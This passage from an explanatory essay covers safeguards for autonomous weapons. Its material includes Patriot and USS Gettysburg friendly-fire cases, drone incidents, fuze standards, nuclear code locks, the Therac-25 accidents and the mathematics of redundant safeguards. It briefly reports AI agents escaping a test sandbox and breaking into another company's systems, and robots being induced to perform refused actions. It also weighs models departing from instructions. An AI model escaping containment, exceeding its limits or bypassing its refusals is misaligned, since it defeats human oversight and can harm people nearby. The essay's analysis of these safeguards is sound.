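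Crew error therefore explains only part of the problem. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software. It makes a similar argument about the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software.

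### What changed after the shootdowns

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check after take-off, and that the cockpit should warn the crew of every kind of transponder failure. In December 2004 the U.S. Army said it had improved Patriot by changing hardware, software and tactics.

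The Defense Science Board wanted a more basic change that would give operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and a repair of the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that this problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

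The Army tried some of this in a new software version. It also tested a fire coordination centre, where a larger team with a wider view of the airspace would decide whether to fire, instead of two people in a van. Hawley, who worked on the evaluation, reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test exercise. Training was also inadequate, so the test poorly measured what the new arrangement could achieve. The later request to release the software mostly left out these human problems, and the Army's own evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. However, Hawley credits the project with revising training to emphasise active thinking over rote drills.

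### The same error at sea in 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One hit its target, and both crew members ejected. The other passed within one or two aircraft lengths of a second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks, and the data link that shares aircraft positions among ships and jets had been down for about three hours that evening. A crew member or a ship system tagged the returning jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and at least one had appeared as an anti-ship missile.

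The evening's plans added to the confusion. The air defence briefing had not reached every unit, and the cruiser's captain was surprised when the Navy reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence at short notice. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that the link and IFF were working. After the first report of the engagement, the officer responsible for the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

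The investigation describes mistakes by sailors, and nothing in the published account suggests that the cruiser was choosing targets by itself. The case is relevant to autonomous weapons because the information was already wrong when the decision to fire was made. A weapon acting on the same information without an operator would have had no better basis for holding fire. This kind of error has also led air defences to shoot down airliners. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human operators and automation, examines the Patriot cases alongside the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

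### The drone boats of 2025

An incident with an uncrewed boat is a much clearer example of changed settings, though no weapon was involved. On 23 June 2025 a support vessel was towing the boat out of a Californian harbour to test autonomy software. A safety lock was supposed to keep the boat out of autonomous mode until it was well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026).

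In autonomous mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, which it could not do while tied to the towboat. The boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The autonomous boat then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his own vessel in the way, and a third boat rescued the man, who was not seriously hurt.

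The 80-metre rule was sensible and would have protected other vessels at sea. It became dangerous because a single message had changed the permission state while the boat was on a tow rope. Afterwards the boats received a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode.

The official account gives less detail. A Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Reuters reports a second accident about a month later, in which one drone boat stalled during a test and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told the agency that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including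 poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. This is consistent with the book's account of the first accident but suggests that the mistaken message was not the only cause. The public evidence on the second accident is little more than video of the collision and this one anonymous source.

A bad setting on one boat endangers whatever is near it, while a maker's faulty update to every munition of one type could remove the same limit from all of them at once. An owner may also remove a limit on purpose, and the weapon then acts within its new limits.

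### Weapons that chose their own targets

A lethal attack by autonomous drones does not necessarily mean that a limit failed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker said that AI had identified the targets, and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. If that is accurate, the drones did what their users wanted, but it is worrying that the users had ruled out so little.

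A Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is harder to classify. Citing the New York Times, Staples (2026) reports in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that the drone's software had been trained to recognise propane tanks and that the drone was sent to attack a petrol station. It missed the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Investigators found a small commercial computer in the wreckage but no antenna, which is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone or could have called off the attack.

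According to this account, the software selected the kind of object it was meant to, and the error came in the final dive. Weapons with human pilots also miss, but a commander who sends a drone without a radio cannot stop it if people appear near the target. Nothing in the account suggests that the drone had its own limit for that situation.

Loss of contact also makes repeated errors more likely. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 commentary, notes that Patriot crews had physical access to their system and could have disabled it to prevent more shootdowns. An autonomous weapon with the same fault and nobody nearby could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. The argument is sound, but physical access does not guarantee that a crew will prevent a repeat, since the second Patriot shootdown happened less than two weeks after the first.

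### What secrecy hides

The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot and the Army inquiries that Hawley quotes are classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its summary on the F/A-18. The Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. An accident may never become public if there are no survivors from the other side, no allied government asks questions and there is no video.

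Cases where a safeguard worked are just as hard to count. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but didn't fire on it, which is public only because the other two engagements led to an inquiry. Nobody outside the military knows how often Patriot software misclassified an aircraft in 2003 and a crew correctly held fire. Without that number, the accident record can show that a failure is possible, but not how often a safeguard works. Armed forces may have good reasons for withholding such data, since an enemy could use it, but the secrecy makes both their assurances and their critics' warnings hard to check.

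### Deception and misleading instructions

An enemy may try to make a weapon detect objects that are not there or miss objects that are. Hall, an autonomy analyst for the US Joint Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that such systems are vulnerable to deception in ways that humans are not, because they lack common sense and a general frame of reference for judging faulty data. The Patriot and Gettysburg accidents suggest that this comparison overrates human operators, who have little chance to apply common sense when they see only an icon.

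*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, explains how such an error gets past the later checks. It divides a robot into four layers: the physical parts, the operating software that connects them, the models that perceive and decide, and the remote services that supply data and updates. Faults usually spread beyond the layer where they start. If a sensor delivers a false reading, the model may reason correctly from it and still approve a harmful action, and a check on the meaning of the order will not detect the error. A false position could defeat even the simple rule that confines the loitering munition to its square.

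The survey also shows that an unlucky reflection and a deliberate attack can cause the same sensor error, so investigators may struggle to identify deception afterwards. None of the accident inquiries described above found that an enemy had deceived the weapon, but an inquiry may be unable to rule this out when the weapon has destroyed itself.

Misleading instructions can make a model apply the wrong limit even when it has identified the scene correctly. Feng and colleagues note that checks on wording alone can miss a harmless-sounding order that leads to a dangerous action. In published tests, researchers have got AI-controlled robots to carry out actions the robots were meant to refuse, though extending this result to weapons remains an extrapolation. Honest misunderstanding may be the more common danger. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, the changed plan confused experienced officers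 even though they could have telephoned, and one of them did call to object.

### A model that departs from its instructions

In the other five cases, somebody could in principle prevent the harm by giving the machine correct data, a clearer order or the right settings. If a model identifies the ambulance and interprets the order to spare it correctly but still attacks, its trained and written limits have both failed, and better information will not help.

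There is no public evidence that an armed machine has ever acted outside its limits. The best-known supposed case, a US Air Force official's account of a rogue drone that turned on humans, spread around the world in 2023, but it described a "thought experiment", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.

Civilian software gives a more serious reason for concern. In the summer of 2026, two experimental OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environment in which the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) treats this as a warning about armed drones. The comparison is partly justified, because the agents crossed a boundary that was meant to contain them. But they were being tested on hacking and could plan and act over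 many steps, whereas a narrow image recogniser has no comparable way to pursue a goal of its own.

The danger therefore depends on what kind of AI a weapon carries. With today's narrow recognition systems, misperception and bad settings deserve far more attention than departure from instructions. When a munition plans its own attack from a written order, it is reasonable to guard against such departures before anyone has seen one, and the safeguard would have to work even if the model did not follow instructions.

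## What is a hardware interlock, and how do existing weapons use one?

A hardware interlock is a physical device that prevents an action until set conditions hold, whatever the main software commands. For example, the door switch on a microwave oven cuts power to the part that makes the microwaves while the door is open, and the oven's control program cannot restore it. Weapons had interlocks long before they had software, so engineers can build on existing designs when they want a safeguard that works even if an AI model fails to follow its instructions.

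A software check, by contrast, is code that reviews an action and allows or blocks it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) describes "deterministic checkpoints", at which an operator or a simple, predictable program reviews what the complex software plans to do. A runtime monitor is one way to build such a checkpoint. Engineers can test the simple program thoroughly, but it works only if the rest of the computer system carries out its decision.

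An interlock prevents a machine from operating until the right conditions exist. An off switch stops a machine that is already running, but only if someone notices a problem and can reach the switch. A self-destruct device also acts after launch, ending the flight by destroying the weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, makes similar distinctions. A permissive action link prevents arming or launch until someone enters a code, and a trajectory-sensing subsystem blocks arming until the weapon has experienced the conditions of its flight. Both are interlocks. The chapter also describes a command disablement system, with which a person can make a warhead inoperable, and an active protection system, which damages critical parts when it senses unauthorised access. These are not interlocks, because they disable a weapon after something has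 gone wrong.

### Fail-safe design

An interlock is fail-safe if its own failure leaves the weapon unable to fire. Such a device blocks firing whenever it lacks power or a signal, so a flat battery, a broken wire or a lost radio link prevents firing just as a refusal would. By contrast, a munition that strikes unless its supervisor objects will still strike if a lost link stops the objection from reaching it.

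The U.S. Department of Defense guide applies the idea to whole machines. After a serious failure, an unmanned weapon should move to a safe state that its designers chose in advance. Crews should treat the machine as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe, and should load and energise its weapons as late as possible. Which states are safe depends on what the machine is doing. In the guide's example, "weapons armed" is an unsafe state before deployment but a safe one, "except to the enemy", when the machine is engaging a target.

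A weapon designed not to fire when something breaks will sometimes fail to fire on a legitimate order. People who work on nuclear weapons talk of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. The U.S. Department of Defense handbook treats these as separate goals. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as intended, while safety concerns how things fail and depends mostly on passive measures.

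For the loitering munition, fail-safe design means only that a loss of power should not make the warhead explode. The munition will still fall, and it will still contain explosive when somebody finds it. Faults that create false signals are harder to guard against than a loss of power, so weapon designers require at least two launch conditions that an accident is unlikely to reproduce.

### Fuzes

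A fuze sets off the warhead, and the safe-and-arm device is the fuze's safety mechanism. A mechanical safe-and-arm device uses a barrier to separate a small, sensitive charge from the main explosive. An electronic one holds back the energy that would start the explosion.

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off by accident. *Proving Fuze Safety*, a briefing by a US Army fuze engineer (Redington, 2024), dates the requirement for two independent launch conditions to the Second World War. It adds that most of the safety rules exist because soldiers and civilians were killed.

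The American rules are now in a military standard, MIL-STD-1316. Edition F dates from 2017, and a February 2023 notice confirmed it as current, according to SAI Global's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). The standard requires at least two independent safety features that minimise the potential for common-cause failures, according to a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association. The previous edition, which eMilSpec reproduces, required each feature to prevent unintentional arming.

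According to another NDIA presentation, two features are "independent" only if neither the failure nor the subversion of one can affect the other, and if they sense different kinds of condition. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different, presumably because the same push produces both. An artillery shell accelerates violently in the barrel and also spins rapidly. A fall from a lorry might produce a similar jolt, but not the spin as well.

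The presentation also says that a fuze should preferably have its own sensors, separate from those that guide the weapon. Edition F allows some mixing where designers cannot isolate the safety features. Any software that helps enable those features then counts as part of the fuze and must meet the standard. The designers must also justify the arrangement to a review authority. An AI model that could itself satisfy the fuze's conditions would have to meet the standard as a fuze component, which is a strong reason to keep the model separate from the fuze.

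Redington gives the highest failure rates the standard accepts for launched munitions. Safe separation is the distance at which an explosion no longer endangers the people who launched the weapon.

| Phase | Arms too early | Explodes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

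If an army had 200,000 munitions that only just met these limits, it could expect fewer than one to arm before launch. About 200 might arm before reaching a safe distance, although an armed munition still needs a trigger to explode.

Engineers can't launch millions of fuzes to confirm such rates, so they calculate them with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to an accident. If an accident requires two independent faults, their probabilities multiply, so two features that each fail once in 1,000 cases will both fail about once in a million. The result depends heavily on independence. If a single event also defeats both features once in every 100,000 cases, the combined rate rises to about 11 in a million, which is 11 times the limit for the period before launch.

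According to Redington, the Army's fuze safety review board has engineers assign software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100 per cent in this calculation. The fuze can still pass if a physical feature with a low failure rate stands between the software and the explosion. In his example, software controls the trigger. Engineers need not analyse the trigger program in detail, because the fuze must meet the limit even if the program fires at the worst moment. An AI model could replace that program without changing this part of the calculation.

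Redington admits that the calculation is only as good as its assumptions, and no list of possible failures is complete. In one case from his 40 years of experience, certified components failed because somebody had marked them "pass".

A more basic limitation is that the fuze protects the people who make, carry and launch the munition, but not an ambulance several kilometres away. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* required makers to calculate failure rates only for the period from the factory until the munition no longer endangers its own side. After that, the fuze's job is to let the warhead explode.

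### Torpedoes that turn back

A torpedo can remain dangerous to its own side for longer than a shell, because it can steer. On 25 October 1944 one of the submarine USS Tang's own torpedoes circled back and sank her. USS Tullibee had been lost the same way in March 1944, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. Both warheads had armed by then, as designed, so a safe-and-arm device offered no further protection.

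After the war, the US Navy's Mark 35 torpedo had an "anti-circular feature" to keep it from turning back on the vessel that launched it, according to NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons. Such devices generally measure how far a torpedo has turned from its launch direction and shut it down if it has turned too far.

The torpedo could not recognise a friendly ship, so its designers relied on its direction, which an instrument could measure. As a result, the interlock could also stop a torpedo that was correctly chasing an enemy back past the launching ship. The Mark 35 was meant to circle while it searched, so a simple ban on turning would have made it useless.

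The feature protected only the launching vessel. In one exercise described by NavWeaps, a Mark 35 torpedo homed in on a contact and hit something solid that was not the target submarine. The review board declared the run invalid, but some speculated unofficially that the torpedo had hit a "snooper" submarine spying on the exercise.

The Mark 35 also had two manual safety switches, one of which prevented the battery from starting by accident. Crews had to set both when they loaded the torpedo. Destroyer crews, who had less experience than the development technicians, kept overlooking the battery switch, so their torpedoes did not run. The designers removed that switch, and recorded "material failures" fell sharply. The decision was probably sensible, but they removed a safeguard because it was awkward to use, without anyone having shown that the hazard was gone.

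### Codes for nuclear weapons

Fuzes and anti-circular devices respond to physical conditions, and they work the same way for anyone who launches the weapon. A permissive action link restricts who can use the weapon, because a higher level of command can withhold the code.

The United States adopted these links because it had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe. Officials wanted to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents summarised by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allies in Europe until there were plans to install the links.

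Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for a permissive link in a memo attached to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It could stop a disturbed individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or, most difficult of all, make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought that existing measures partly met the first aim and that the last needed more research. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of five options, which covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. Wiesner estimated that this option would cost about $23 million and that installation would be complete by August 1964.

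The memo did not specify who should hold the codes. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold them, including, if necessary, the American officer guarding a weapon. That would restore the readiness and degree of control that existed before the lock. A link therefore enforces a decision about authority that people have to make separately and can change without altering the hardware.

The best known dispute over the handling of codes concerns the Minuteman missile. It involves a panel in the launch control centre, though it is often told as a story about permissive action links. The U.S. Department of Defense handbook lists the launch codes of such missiles separately from those links. Blair (2015), a former launch officer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote that until 1977 the panel unlocked the missiles when it was set to eight zeros, and that the crews knew this and had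 to confirm the setting as part of their checklists. The Pentagon told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair has the better evidence. He cites a 1973 technical manual that gives all zeros as the normal setting, and a launch checklist that has no step for entering a code. He also quotes the declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to that history, the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability", so the crews had everything they needed on site, whatever the digits were.

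The change came about because the command wanted to save money with fewer crews and to let one member of each pair sleep on duty, so it needed a technical barrier to replace the second person's watchfulness. From 1977 the unlocking code came with the launch order. Today a code still enables the missile, and both crew members must then give a "launch vote", according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

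Codes also protect less once a president has released them. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before presidential authorisation, and that the danger is greater after a first limited strike. Britain has relied more on people and procedures. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* reports that the country's Trident missiles have no permissive action links. The Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs had only a simple key until 1998, according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks* (Smith, 2007), a summary of a BBC investigation. No country is known to have had an unauthorised launch, so the absence of one in Britain is weak evidence about whether the links are necessary.

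### Arming modules for small drones

An improvised attack drone often carries a munition made for some other launcher. The munition's original fuze, if it is still fitted, was designed for a different kind of launch. A small drone takes off gently, and its movements may not differ much from those of a box a soldier carries upstairs. This makes it harder to find two physical conditions that clearly distinguish flight from handling. Improvised drones also usually lack a safe-and-arm device designed for them, a calculated failure rate and any outside safety review. The people who assemble and launch them are most immediately at risk.

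Since 2025 the American forces have tried to fix this with standard parts. DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026) reports that the National Armaments Consortium, a group of more than 1,200 companies, universities and other bodies, is working with the Army on common drone fuzes. The consortium's director, Ben Harris, expects the government to guard safety "jealously" and industry to object that some demands will slow production. He thinks changes to proven designs could take 12 months, but a new type of fuze would be more complicated.

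The Army's own module is an electronic safe-and-arm device called HEX. In *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us*, an Army news article, Barth (2026) says that HEX arms in a sequence of steps and guides the user through them with prompts in the drone goggles. Such prompts might have helped the destroyer crews who forgot the battery switch. HEX also recognises which warhead is attached and adjusts its safety and firing settings to match. A wrong identification could produce the wrong safety settings, so the recognition function needs as much scrutiny as the rest of the fuze.

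HEX follows a design standard called the Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK), which the Army has released to manufacturers. CLIK adds power and data connections to the rail that soldiers use to mount accessories on guns, according to the U.S. Army's *Small drone live-fire sorties accelerate Army drone dominance*. CLIK connected American weapons to several commercial drones at the event the article describes.

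Safe-and-arm devices are also part of the Pentagon's largest purchase of cheap drones, the $1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which aims to field more than 200,000 by 2027. The program's warhead competition defined a payload as a warhead, a safe-and-arm device and the interface that connects them to the drone, according to Army Recognition's *Pentagon Selects Northrop Grumman to Arm 200,000 FPV Attack Drones by 2027*. Prus reports in *Northrop Grumman selected as preferred payload provider* that the Pentagon chose five preferred suppliers. Using several suppliers may be safer than using one, since a flaw in a common module could affect every drone that carries it.

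These modules should make armed drones much safer for their users. The Army and press accounts describe safe handling, quick warhead changes and reliable detonation. They do not mention any limit on a drone's targets, or on where or for how long it may strike.

### Which limits could an interlock enforce on the loitering munition?

The loitering munition may attack only military vehicles that aren't carrying wounded people, and only inside its assigned square and within 30 minutes. It might also need an operator's approval. Devices based on existing types of interlock could enforce some of these limits.

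| Limit | Possible interlock | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No explosion near the launch crew | Safe-and-arm device | Two different launch conditions |
| No attack after 30 minutes | Timer that makes the warhead safe again | Its own clock |
| No attack outside the square | Position lock, similar in principle to a torpedo's anti-circular device | A trustworthy position |
| No attack without approval | Lock that needs a code, as on a nuclear weapon | A working link, and whoever holds the code |
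| Military vehicles only, and none with wounded | None | No instrument can measure it |

The time limit is the easiest to enforce because it requires only a clock, not a map or a radio. Treaties already require some naval mines and torpedoes to become harmless after a set time or after missing their target. However, the warhead would have to be able to return to a safe state after arming, which an ordinary fuze doesn't need to do.

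The square is harder to enforce because the interlock has to determine the munition's position on the map, whereas a torpedo's device has to measure only how far the torpedo has turned. If the interlock and the navigation software use the same satellite receiver, one false signal can defeat both. A separate motion sensor would avoid this common-cause failure, but small, cheap sensors lose accuracy during a flight, so the commander would need to leave a margin inside the border.

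A code lock could enforce human authorisation without relying on the software to obey an instruction. If the operator sends the code only after seeing a picture of the target, a lost link leaves the warhead locked, but if the commander enters it before take-off, the lock permits half an hour of autonomous attacks. Even a code sent at the last moment only unlocks the warhead and does not steer it, so the software could still hit a vehicle the operator did not approve.

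No existing type of interlock can enforce the limit on the kind of target. Under the U.S. Department of Defense guide, autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance, but on this munition only the recognition software can determine whether a vehicle fits the definition. Like the torpedo designers, the commander could substitute a measurable limit, such as a smaller square that avoids the road to a field hospital. This would probably reduce the number of ambulances the munition encounters without improving its ability to recognise them.

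## Why put a limit in hardware rather than in software?

Ordinary software can read a clock and compare a position with a map, and it costs almost nothing to copy, so a designer needs a reason to add a physical device that does the same job. The usual argument for hardware has three steps.

An interlock can be simple enough to test completely. Suppose a device on the loitering munition receives four yes-or-no signals: launch sensed, time remaining, position inside the square, approval received. An engineer can test all 16 combinations. For an AI model that receives even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible inputs is more than 3,000 digits long. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recalls in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before the systems were used. After that, they mainly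 had to worry about parts wearing out.

The interlock can also be separate from the AI. If it has its own sensors, power and wiring, it keeps working when the main computer crashes, loads the wrong settings or runs an attacker's program. This advantage comes from the separation rather than from the use of hardware. Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in modern systems, and gives weapons as one example. A switch controlled by the main program gives little protection against an error in that program.

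Finally, an interlock doesn't process language or pictures, so a cleverly worded order or a misleading sign in the scene has no effect on it. An enemy can still feed its sensors a false signal, and the weapon's owner can remove the interlock.

### The Therac-25 accidents

Engineers usually support this argument with the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

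Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed many of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

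An older model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits against this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all of the older machine's safety hardware. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing parts from earlier machines. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

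Hospitals installed 11 of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
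| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysed; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000 to 25,000 in reconstructions | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of related complications in April; already terminally ill |

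At Tyler in March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program put the turntable in the electron position but left the beam at its X-ray settings.

The screen showed "beam ready". When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped, displaying a dose that was far too low and the message "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. Such stops were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not hear or see the patient, who was getting up to find help when the second burst hit.

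The machine had therefore shut itself off both times, but too late. The software waited for three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. An interlock that compared the beam settings with the turntable would have kept the beam from starting.

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter's maximum was 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on at full energy while the turntable was in the aiming position, where the machine should have produced no beam.

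AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After the Hamilton accident it blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not make it fail. It redesigned the switch and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Staff at Yakima later cited this claim as a reason they had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a device, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985, but AECL did not install it at that time. Four of the six overdoses happened after that request. The device would probably have prevented the last one. It might not have prevented the two at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam was wrong, so designers have to choose carefully which conditions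 an interlock checks.

The best evidence for hardware limits comes from the older machine, the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to unusual editing on the console, and found the same programming error that had killed two people at Tyler. On the Therac-20, the error was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

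A hardware interlock can also hide a software fault. The Therac-20's fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had found the cause because the fault had not injured anyone. Meanwhile, AECL's engineers reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the same protective circuits. The owner of an interlock therefore needs to record each time it acts and find out why.

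In February 1987 the FDA, the American regulator, concluded that software alone could not ensure the safe operation of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. The FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL, the manufacturer, advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until it had corrected the machine. The final plan, in July, included a circuit to shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse, an independent turntable sensor, and interlocks between the turntable and the beam. Hardware designs contain mistakes too. An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's description of the new turntable circuit had swapped the "high" and "low" signals. But that error could be found by reading the description, whereas an FDA official quoted by Leveson and Turner thought it impossible to find every way the software might fail.

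Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering, a failure to follow up reports and misplaced faith in risk figures. They conclude that engineers should keep the standard interlocks when they add computer control to dangerous machines, so that no single software error can cause a disaster. They don't conclude that such machines should do without software. They warned in 1993 that makers of weapon systems were among those replacing interlocks with software.

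### How much does a second safeguard add?

The chance that two independent safeguards both fail is the product of their failure rates, as in a fuze's fault tree. If the safeguards are not independent, the second rate must be how often the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed. The rates below are illustrative, and the robot models that Jindal and colleagues tested failed much more often than one time in 100.

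| Situation | Model fails | Interlock fails when the model has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A shared cause | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| An enemy can make the model fail at will | Always | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A shared cause might be a power supply, a satellite receiver or a mission file that both safeguards use. In this example, it makes a double failure ten times as likely. If engineers made the interlock 100 times as reliable in isolation but left the shared cause in place, the rate of double failure would fall only from ten in a million to about nine. Giving the interlock its own battery or sensor would help more.

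If an enemy can fool the model whenever he likes, the model adds no protection, and the chance that any attempt gets through is the interlock's own failure rate. Even this assumes that his method doesn't also affect the interlock.

It is hard to show that two channels fail independently. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues warn in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that engineers cannot assume this for two software-based channels, and so cannot simply multiply their failure rates. They allow an exception where one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning it may contain no fault that could make it fail. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) study such a pair, in which one channel is complex, the other is extremely simple and thoroughly analysed, and either can bring the system to a safe state.

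If an interlock is simple enough that its design may be free of faults, engineers can put an upper bound on the chance that it and the model fail together. They multiply the model's failure rate by the probability that the interlock's design contains a fault. If the model fails once in 100 and the probability of a design fault is one in 1,000, the bound is one in 100,000. The bound holds even if their failures are related, because a perfect interlock works however the model fails. This is the most rigorous argument for simplicity, but it covers only design faults, so engineers must allow separately for worn contacts and false signals.

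Leveson distrusts such calculations when software is involved. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a probability estimate to argue that the accident could not happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that others can verify from observations, measurements or tests. Her sample consists of accidents, so it doesn't show how often such estimates were right. But AECL's one in 100 billion is a good reason to use the table to compare designs rather than to predict how many people a weapon will wrongly kill.

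### What can a clean test record prove?

Doctors face the same problem with an operation that has not yet gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. This is because, if each case independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that none of n cases goes wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

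The Tyler hospital had used its Therac-25 on more than 500 patients over two years before the first serious accident. By this rule, that record showed only that the risk was below about 0.6 per cent per patient, and only if future treatments resembled past ones. They did not, because the operator had become faster at typing with practice, and the fault appeared only when somebody typed fast.

To show that an interlock fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A test rig that operated the interlock every ten seconds could finish in three and a half days. To support a rate of one in a million by testing the complete weapon, they would need about three million realistic trials, which no armed force is likely to run. If the weapon has separate safeguards, engineers can test each one and combine the results, but the combined estimate is only as reliable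 as the evidence that the safeguards fail independently. Trials under ordinary conditions also provide little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against an enemy who is searching for conditions in which they fail.

### What can hardware check?

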